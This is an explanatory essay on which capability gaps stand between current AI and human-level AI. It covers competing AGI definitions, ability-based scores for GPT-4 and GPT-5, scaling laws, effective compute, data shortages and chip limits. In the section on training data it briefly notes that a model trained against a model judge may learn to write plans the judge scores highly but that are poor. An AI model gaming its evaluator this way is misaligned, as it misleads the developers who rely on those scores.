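# Which capability improvements are needed to reach human-level AI, and which are needed only beyond it

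## What human-level AI means and how current systems are built

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that performs at least as well as people across a stated range of tasks. Many people call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with several competing definitions. Researchers disagree about what today's systems still lack, and they often mix the question of what an AI needs to match people with the question of what it needs to go far beyond them.

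Which abilities AI needs can depend on how human-level AI is defined. A threshold such as "does any office job as well as a typical office worker" requires certain abilities, and others can wait, however much they matter later. Learning may be one such ability. People learn from experience all their lives, often from few examples, while current systems mostly stop learning when their training ends and need far more data. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at AI Futures (2025), a group that models AI progress, counts these as the two most plausible limits of present methods, but he is not sure that either must be overcome before AI can automate AI research. He argues that much larger versions of current systems might do nearly all of that work. Pooled experience from every deployed copy could make up for the inefficient use of data, and huge files of notes, together with regular retraining, could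 substitute for lasting learning. Better methods would follow soon after. On this view, humanlike learning is a long-run advance, meaning a development that AI needs to go well beyond human level but not to reach it. Kokotajlo may be wrong, and his argument concerns only the automation of AI research, so humanlike learning could still be necessary under another definition of human-level AI.

### Which people and which tasks

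In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. By some definitions, AGI had arrived years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came with the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. He separates generality from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while those early models were general but not very good. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to learn from the entire internet first.

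*Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's covers "most economically valuable work", Google's covers most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes AGI as often meaning a match for human performance at all tasks. These definitions leave open whether "human" means the best person at each task, an average person, someone picked at random, or humanity as a whole. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no clear reference point and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since a definition can specify the people and the tasks, but it is a fair criticism of definitions that don't. The choice of people can matter a great deal. Chess programs spent about four decades within the human range, progressing from beating beginners to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov, according to *The slow traversal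 of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015).

Surveys of AI researchers use two strict definitions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it. Respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although the two definitions sound almost equivalent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records an older, weaker sense of HLMI, in which a system can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person.

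*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, uses a narrower range of tasks and a more exact standard. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The human standard is that of 2025, and running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. This definition therefore requires efficiency as well as strong professional performance, but it doesn't require physical skills.

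*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines AGI as a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first such system will be superhuman on many of those tasks, because current models already are. Once a system passes the human level in mathematics, further gains in mathematics bring it no closer to AGI in this sense, and its weakest abilities determine when it qualifies. Words like "most" and "90%" in a definition therefore matter a lot, because they determine how many weak abilities a system may still have.

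An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that could replace all the human coders at a leading AI project. By AI Futures' definition, the project would move as fast with an AC and no human coders as with human coders and no AI, with the AC using 5% of the project's computing power. This milestone doesn't require breadth, so an AC need not know any law or medicine. An AC matters because it would speed up the research that leads to other AI advances.

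Superintelligence (ASI), which lies well past all of these thresholds, is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures puts the gap between an ASI and the best human at twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Because an entire research field can do far more than the median person, ASI may have many requirements that no human-level threshold includes.

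### One system under several definitions

Suppose a system does every existing remote job cheaply and as well as a top professional, but cannot learn a new job after training or handle physical objects. Whether it counts as "human-level" depends on the definition, and definitions that exclude it do so for different reasons.

| Definition | Does the lack of learning rule it out? | Does the lack of hands rule it out? |
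|---|---|---|
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Only if some task consists of learning | Yes |
| FAOL (AI Impacts) | No, if someone could build another machine for the new job | Yes |
| AGI (Longitudinal Expert AI Panel) | No, unless more than a tenth of a job's tasks depend on it | No |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Unclear | No |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures) | No, if it can keep up with the project's code | No |

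None of these definitions clearly makes learning a requirement in its own right, but others do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including lasting storage of new memories, and deliberately leave out motor skills. Their definition therefore excludes the imaginary system because it doesn't learn, not because it has no hands, which is the reverse of the result under FAOL. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and so still have a kind of amnesia.

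The table has an "unclear" entry because Genewein and colleagues borrow part of their definition of AGI. They require only most cognitive tasks, so a system might qualify while lacking one ability. But they equate their AGI with a level in an earlier DeepMind framework, *Levels of AGI*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), general systems in that framework also perform metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. There is a similar ambiguity about "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a milestone between human level and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes learning new skills in its definition. AI Futures tests for the same milestone by asking whether an AI could automate 95% of American remote jobs, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources, which allows time to retrain the AI.

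*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) divides definitions of AGI into those based on being able to do any task and those based on being able to learn any task. The second family leaves unclear whether retraining by the developer counts as learning. If it does, a system that needs a week of retraining for a new job can still learn it, only slowly and with help. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favours definitions by learning because the speed of adaptation can be measured, whereas a definition by performance needs an ever-growing set of tests. It also objects that a definition restricted to cognitive tasks is not really general, since it excludes abilities such as walking.

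Hendrycks and colleagues avoid some of the confusion by naming related milestones separately. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Recursive AI" can run the whole cycle of AI research without human input. Either could arrive before or after AGI. For example, the imaginary system does all remote work well but doesn't meet the well-educated-adult standard. Since AI research is largely remote work, that system might still be able to build a successor that learns.

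### How a current system is made and run

Most leading systems are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine its output for a given input. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, typically by guessing the next word of a passage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Predicting well requires more than grammar, so the model also learns a great deal about the world.

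Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good work in a particular field and rewarding it for answers that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which has become important for mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the answer with the correct one or runs the program against its tests, and the algorithm changes the weights to make successful approaches more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, so developers can repeat this process at enormous scale. But the method requires an automatic check, and a lot of valuable work, such as advising a client or choosing a research question, doesn't have one.

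A trained model can also do better if it spends more computation on each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The safety report illustrates this with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the intermediate steps answers "sugar cube" and explains the choice. A reasoning model compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and answers correctly. According to the report, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from using more computation per answer and from the later training stages, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger and pretraining them on more data.

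A model's context window holds everything it can take into account at one moment: the instructions, any documents, and its own earlier steps. Programmers load whole codebases into the window, which partly makes up for the model's lack of long-term memory but takes a lot of computation. Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare the window to human working memory, judged in late 2025 that this approach fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

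The last component is the harness, also called scaffolding, which is ordinary software that surrounds the model and supplies its tools, notes and context. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or run a program. The harness carries it out and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. Repeating this loop turns a model that produces text into an agent that carries out tasks. The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A low score may therefore reflect the harness more than any missing ability in the model.

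A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. During use, only the text in the context window and any files or databases the harness keeps can change, so a system that appears to remember a customer is probably reading saved notes. Developers do update their models, by training them further and by connecting them to sources of recent facts, but they decide when to do so, and these updates differ from the way an employee gets better at a job by doing it.

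### Prosaic AGI

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised an early form of the question of whether methods like these could reach human level without some deeper discovery. He described "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour although its builders have found no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. They would still fill in many details and learn which approach succeeds.

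Christiano put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous thirty years were evidence for it, because learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that depend on understanding thought. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within ten to twenty years, a period that began in 2026. His main concern was safety. If known methods might be enough, researchers could start work at once on making such systems do what people want, instead of waiting to see what advanced AI would look like.

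Christiano's criterion allows for new methods, even very important ones, as long as they don't explain intelligence. The transformer was invented after 2016 and reshaped the field, yet everything since 2016 has arguably been prosaic: larger networks, more data, and reinforcement learning, which Christiano already expected to be the most likely way of training a superhuman system. A finer division is more useful for judging what is still missing. Keep the Future Human, an essay that assessed the systems of mid-2024, asked whether each weak ability would reach human level with more of the same, with the addition of techniques developers already knew, or only with a really new direction in research.

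## Listing the missing abilities and judging how large an advance each needs

Sorting the gaps by the research each one needs starts with listing them. The most detailed list comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who based it on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the psychological theory behind most modern intelligence tests. The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues drop six physical or sensory ones and build their ten from the rest.

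Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% represents a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten. The framework describes tasks and gives examples, and graders can try the tasks by hand or use the best tests available at the time. Because there is no fixed set of questions, companies can't simply train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

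| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
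| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find every "x" in a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

These figures combine narrower scores. In retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for working out rules from examples, and no marks for adapting to feedback.

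In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is a poor guide to current models. For example, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists adaptation as one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 requires in combination, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on that test.

### The average and the weakest ability

A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on memory storage averages 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% on all ten.

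Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Each *s* is the score on one ability, and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

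| Imaginary system | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 30% | 93% | 89% | 81% | 30% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (his total is a point higher than the original) to 24%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. That gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but a number a thousand times smaller would halve it. The general point still holds, as raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% would add only three points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean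 to about 55%.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they advise evaluators to publish the score for each ability along with the total. But a weak ability holds a system back only on tasks that need it and can't be done another way. A deaf historian, for example, might score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Being unable to remember last week would hold a system back in nearly all office jobs, while lacking a sense of rhythm would matter in only a few.

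Some gaps also have partial workarounds. Long context windows stand in for lasting memory, and search tools let a model look up a fact instead of recalling it wrongly. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality, since a search tool doesn't build up experience. A workaround doesn't count under a definition based on abilities, but it counts wherever it works under one based on doing jobs at a given cost.

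### Three sizes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, go through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judge how large an advance each one needs. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the ten-ability definition. They distinguish three sizes:

- **Incremental improvement**, which they call business as usual, comes from known methods through more computing power, better data and ordinary engineering.
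- **A standard breakthrough** is a new method on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024.
- **A paradigm shift** reshapes the field, as the pretrained transformer did.

A standard breakthrough can be a big step. On an index of overall AI capability kept by the research group Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

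Khoja and Hiscott expect incremental improvement to close every gap except continual learning. They argue that GPT-5's remaining reasoning mistakes are mostly mistakes of perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the patterns as text, which put them above most people. Vision and spatial memory were also improving quickly. In audio, the startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the largest companies, which suggests that those companies had other priorities, not that the problem was hard.

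Their argument about hallucinations is similar. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, which tests models on very specific facts without internet access. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers far less often, at close to human rates, so some known method probably helps reduce hallucinations.

Continual learning has no such trend to extend, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. They cite the attention it now gets from leading companies and the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that several ideas close to current methods might work. This is weaker evidence than a rising score. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is also optimistic about this problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers catastrophic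 forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old, "totally curable". But he also thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so he probably wouldn't agree that only one breakthrough is missing.

Khoja and Hiscott's optimism about the other gaps is also questionable, because they often extrapolate from the progress between older models and GPT-5. That period included the first reasoning models, which they classify as a standard breakthrough. If the progress depended on that breakthrough, continuing at the same pace might require another. Their argument is weakest for intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance and they rely on general progress to raise the score.

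Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a total above 95% requires more than half marks on every one. His forecast therefore assumes that someone will have made the breakthrough in continual learning by then.

### Other lists

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, listed the missing abilities as reasoning, long-term memory, consistency, inventing scientific hypotheses, and hierarchical planning (breaking a plan into steps and smaller steps). *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post that quotes this interview, adds two items from a later podcast, continual learning and world models (a general understanding of how the world behaves). In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz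 (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs. He said that scaling up known ideas might be enough, but he thought this less likely.

Hassabis agrees with Khoja and Hiscott about continual learning, but he requires more of AGI than they do. It must have every cognitive capability that people have, including the kind of invention that led Einstein to general relativity, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. A well-educated adult can match neither Einstein nor those athletes. Invention at Einstein's level is therefore required for human-level AI as Hassabis defines it, but is a long-run advance under the ten-ability definition. When Kantrowitz suggested that such a system would be superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done these things.

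Hassabis has changed his forecast for AGI more than his list of missing abilities. In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, and a year later he expected it in five to ten. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), which attributes his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents. Yet in April 2026 he still named continual learning, memory and uneven reasoning as obstacles. Either he expects them to be solved quickly, or some of them matter less than he once thought.

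*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) gives a much longer list, with 23 requirements, including causal reasoning, a link between words and the things they refer to, cultural transmission, and participation in institutions. Bakshi argues that none of them reduces to another, because they belong to different levels of description, much as economics doesn't reduce to physics. If so, no single advance could produce AGI.

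That doesn't follow, because one training method could improve abilities that need separate explanations, just as feeding a child increases both height and weight. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many AI abilities rose together as the computing power used for pretraining increased. Bakshi specifies results that would count against the argument, such as a single model improving about equally on physical tasks and formal reasoning without special training for either.

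Bakshi analyses only six of the requirements in depth and accepts that the list is provisional and may include features of human intelligence that other kinds of intelligence don't need. Some of the requirements also seem to belong to societies more than to individuals. An AI could match one office worker without having the problem-solving capacity of a whole legal system.

### How earlier lists have fared

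In 2023 Bubeck and colleagues argued in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that they showed it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. The ten-ability framework gives the same model zero for reasoning about novel problems. The two assessments rest on different tests, and their disagreement shows how much a list of missing abilities depends on who draws it up.

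GPT-4's low scores can serve as a list of gaps from 2023, and GPT-5's scores show what had become of them two years later:

| Gap in GPT-4 | State in GPT-5 | Likely kind of advance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Closed | Standard breakthrough (reasoning models) |
| Deduction and planning | Closed | Standard breakthrough (reasoning models) |
| Reading long documents | Closed | Incremental (larger context window) |
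| Speech recognition | Closed | Incremental (audio support) |
| Seeing and generating images | Partly closed | Incremental (image support) |
| Hallucinations | Open | |
| Long-term memory storage | Open | |

None of the closed gaps needed a paradigm shift, which supports Khoja and Hiscott's view that known methods and an occasional breakthrough can achieve a lot. Memory storage is the exception in both periods. But the test is generous, because Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-4 in 2025, when they already knew what later models could do.

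Hassabis's list of January 2025 is a fairer test because he made it in advance. Fifteen months later, memory and reasoning were still on it, but the complaint about reasoning was now that a model could solve a complex mathematical problem and then get elementary logic wrong, as 24matins summarises it. People who make such lists seem fairly good at spotting real weaknesses but less good at judging how soon each will shrink.

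### Human tests and unnoticed obstacles

Short intelligence tests work for people because human abilities tend to go together. Almost everyone who can do calculus can also remember what they did yesterday, so a psychologist can infer a lot from a few tasks. That inference fails for GPT-5, which gets full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. A test can also measure something different in a machine. Raven's matrices, which are meant to test reasoning, largely tested vision in models of GPT-5's generation.

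In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different set of ten abilities, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). They leave out speed as a separate ability because it depends partly on hardware. Removing speed from the older framework would raise GPT-5's average from 57% to 60%. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will have abilities that people lack.

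Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same unpublished tasks to an AI and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This would produce a profile showing what share of those adults the AI beats on each ability. The AI and the adults should have the same tools, because letting only the model search the web during a history test would measure its search skills instead of its memory. The researchers consider existing tests insufficient, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

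Even a careful list may leave out something important. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If nearly all adults can do something equally well, such as keeping a goal in mind for a month, it causes little difference in their test scores, so a theory built on those scores may omit it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-ability definition excludes autonomous agency and measures breadth across subjects, not success under new conditions. Autonomy and success under new conditions could both matter a great deal in a real job.

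*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* suggests that forecasters should estimate a date for each missing ability separately, and that doing so would probably make most people's AGI forecasts later. This could expose wishful thinking about known obstacles, but it can't account for obstacles nobody has noticed. Khoja's forecast avoids this problem only because it predicts a score on a fixed list of ten abilities. A model could score above 95% and still fail as an employee because it lacks something not on the list. Trials on whole jobs can reveal such failures before anyone has identified their cause, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on real workflows as well as on separate abilities.

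## Whether more computing power and data would be enough

Khoja and Hiscott expect incremental improvement to close most of the gaps, which will happen only if more computing power and data keep producing better models. People who share that expectation may still disagree about whether more computing power and data would be enough to reach human level. The boldest claim is that today's methods would get there if developers ran them with far more of both. A more cautious claim is that those methods would also need incremental improvements, such as cleaner data and longer context windows. Sceptics claim that at least one necessary ability needs a new method, however large the models become.

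### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. Researchers measure the error as loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula:

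$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters (mainly the network's weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be guessed. The term with *N* is the extra loss from a limited model, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from limited training data. Both terms shrink more slowly as *N* and *D* grow. Enlarging the model without adding data soon reduces the loss only slightly, because the data term stays the same.

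Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of data takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with a larger computing budget should increase model size and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about four times the data, and it did better on a large range of tasks.

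The constants they published were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, a tenfold increase in computing power, split equally between model size and data, works out as follows:

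| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| **Total loss** | **1.97** | **1.92** |

The tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that training can remove, and another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left. But total loss falls only slightly. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 16%.

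This calculation reflects the practice of 2022. Chinchilla used 20 training tokens per parameter, but according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that its predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated to larger ones. The formula also covers only pretraining, which no longer accounts for most of developers' training compute.

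You can't tell from a loss of 1.92 what the model can do, which is a bigger problem for anyone asking about human-level AI. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small fall could come from slightly better grammar everywhere or from a new ability to do algebra. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) looked at 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved in a regular way as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Sudden jumps are especially hard to predict because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, all the smaller models score about the same.

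*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) does report, however, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. But researchers can't tell in advance which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached. Once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Extrapolation therefore works fairly well for abilities that are already improving, but not for memory storage, which had shown no progress by GPT-5.

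### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer get the same performance from less computing power. Forecasters often account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together multiply effective compute by about 12 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar figures, with fivefold annual growth in compute and a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency.

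Most of the growth in raw compute comes from spending. 80,000 Hours breaks the fourfold figure into a 2.5-fold rise in spending, a 1.3-fold rise in the processing power of chips, and another 1.3-fold gain from adapting chips to AI. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by only about 70% a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the newer one matched the older with less training compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

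The gains also haven't been steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over a decade, and found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. For very small runs, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in that time, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. For runs of the size common in 2023, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from balancing model size and data as Chinchilla did.

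The historical trend in effective compute complicates the claim that scale is enough, because it includes gains from the transformer, which was a paradigm shift. A forecaster who extends that trend may be assuming another discovery of the same size while appearing to rely only on bigger data centres.

### Running out of text

Under the Chinchilla rule, developers need about three times as much text for every tenfold increase in computing power. Epoch AI estimates the stock of public text written by people at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 70 to 700 times the amount used to train Chinchilla. Because the training sets of leading language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, Epoch AI thought in 2025 that developers could use up this stock before 2030, and plausibly before 2027.

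Developers can train on the same text several times, though a model learns less from each repetition. They can also use images, audio and video, which might increase the stock of training data tenfold or more. That would help only if models learn something useful from the extra data, and models in 2025 were still weaker with images than with text.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. The internet contains many finished reports and working programs, but few records of the months of decisions, dead ends and meetings behind them. According to 80,000 Hours, part of the strongest case against rapid progress is that long, poorly defined tasks are missing from the training data and their results are hard to check. A company could collect such data by recording its own staff at work, but this would be slow because recording a year-long project takes a year.

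The usual reply is that models can now produce their own training data. For example, a developer can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the solutions that pass an automatic check, and train the next model on them. The next model can solve harder problems, and its solutions become new data. Reinforcement learning environments extend this to agents by giving them checkable tasks to attempt in, for instance, a copy of a website or a codebase with tests. These methods can start from very little human-made data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers.

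80,000 Hours argues that training on checked solutions largely solves the data shortage for pretraining. These solutions can be better than internet text because they include all the reasoning and their answers are known to be right. The same could apply to long tasks, since an agent that finishes a project leaves a complete record of how it did so.

Without an automatic check, though, the developer can't tell good solutions from plausible bad ones and may train the next model on the previous one's mistakes. Recognising a good business plan is easier than writing one, so developers can use another model as the judge. But a model trained this way may learn to write plans that the judge scores highly, even if they aren't good. Some evidence suggests that skills learned on checkable work carry over to other work. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, got better at legal reasoning although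 OpenAI doesn't seem to have trained it for that. 80,000 Hours concludes that skills transfer "at least a bit".

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures after reasoning models appeared, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This is what one would expect if the training behind reasoning models mostly improves what developers train for, but the evidence is weak because the test had only about a year of results from before those models.

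### Power, chips and money

*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argued that training compute could keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest model would then take about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations to train, around 1,000 times as many as the largest models of 2025. A single training run would need roughly 10 gigawatts of electricity, which only the largest power plants can produce, whereas the largest runs in 2025 used somewhat over 100 megawatts. The hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI thought developers could manage this, partly by spreading a run over several data centres, and saw investors' willingness to pay as the main uncertainty.

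Money looks like less of an obstacle than it did. According to 80,000 Hours, by October 2026 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $100 billion a year and growing more than fivefold annually. OpenAI and Anthropic can also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026), they may do so rapidly for a few years, after which further scaling would require an economic transformation.

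Chip production may be the tighter limit. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that from 2029 ASML might support only 20% growth in chip production each year. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, available computing power would then grow by a little over 50% annually instead of tripling or more, and progress that would otherwise take two years would take three to five. Electricity is a problem too. If chips keep selling at the current rate, AI will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%.

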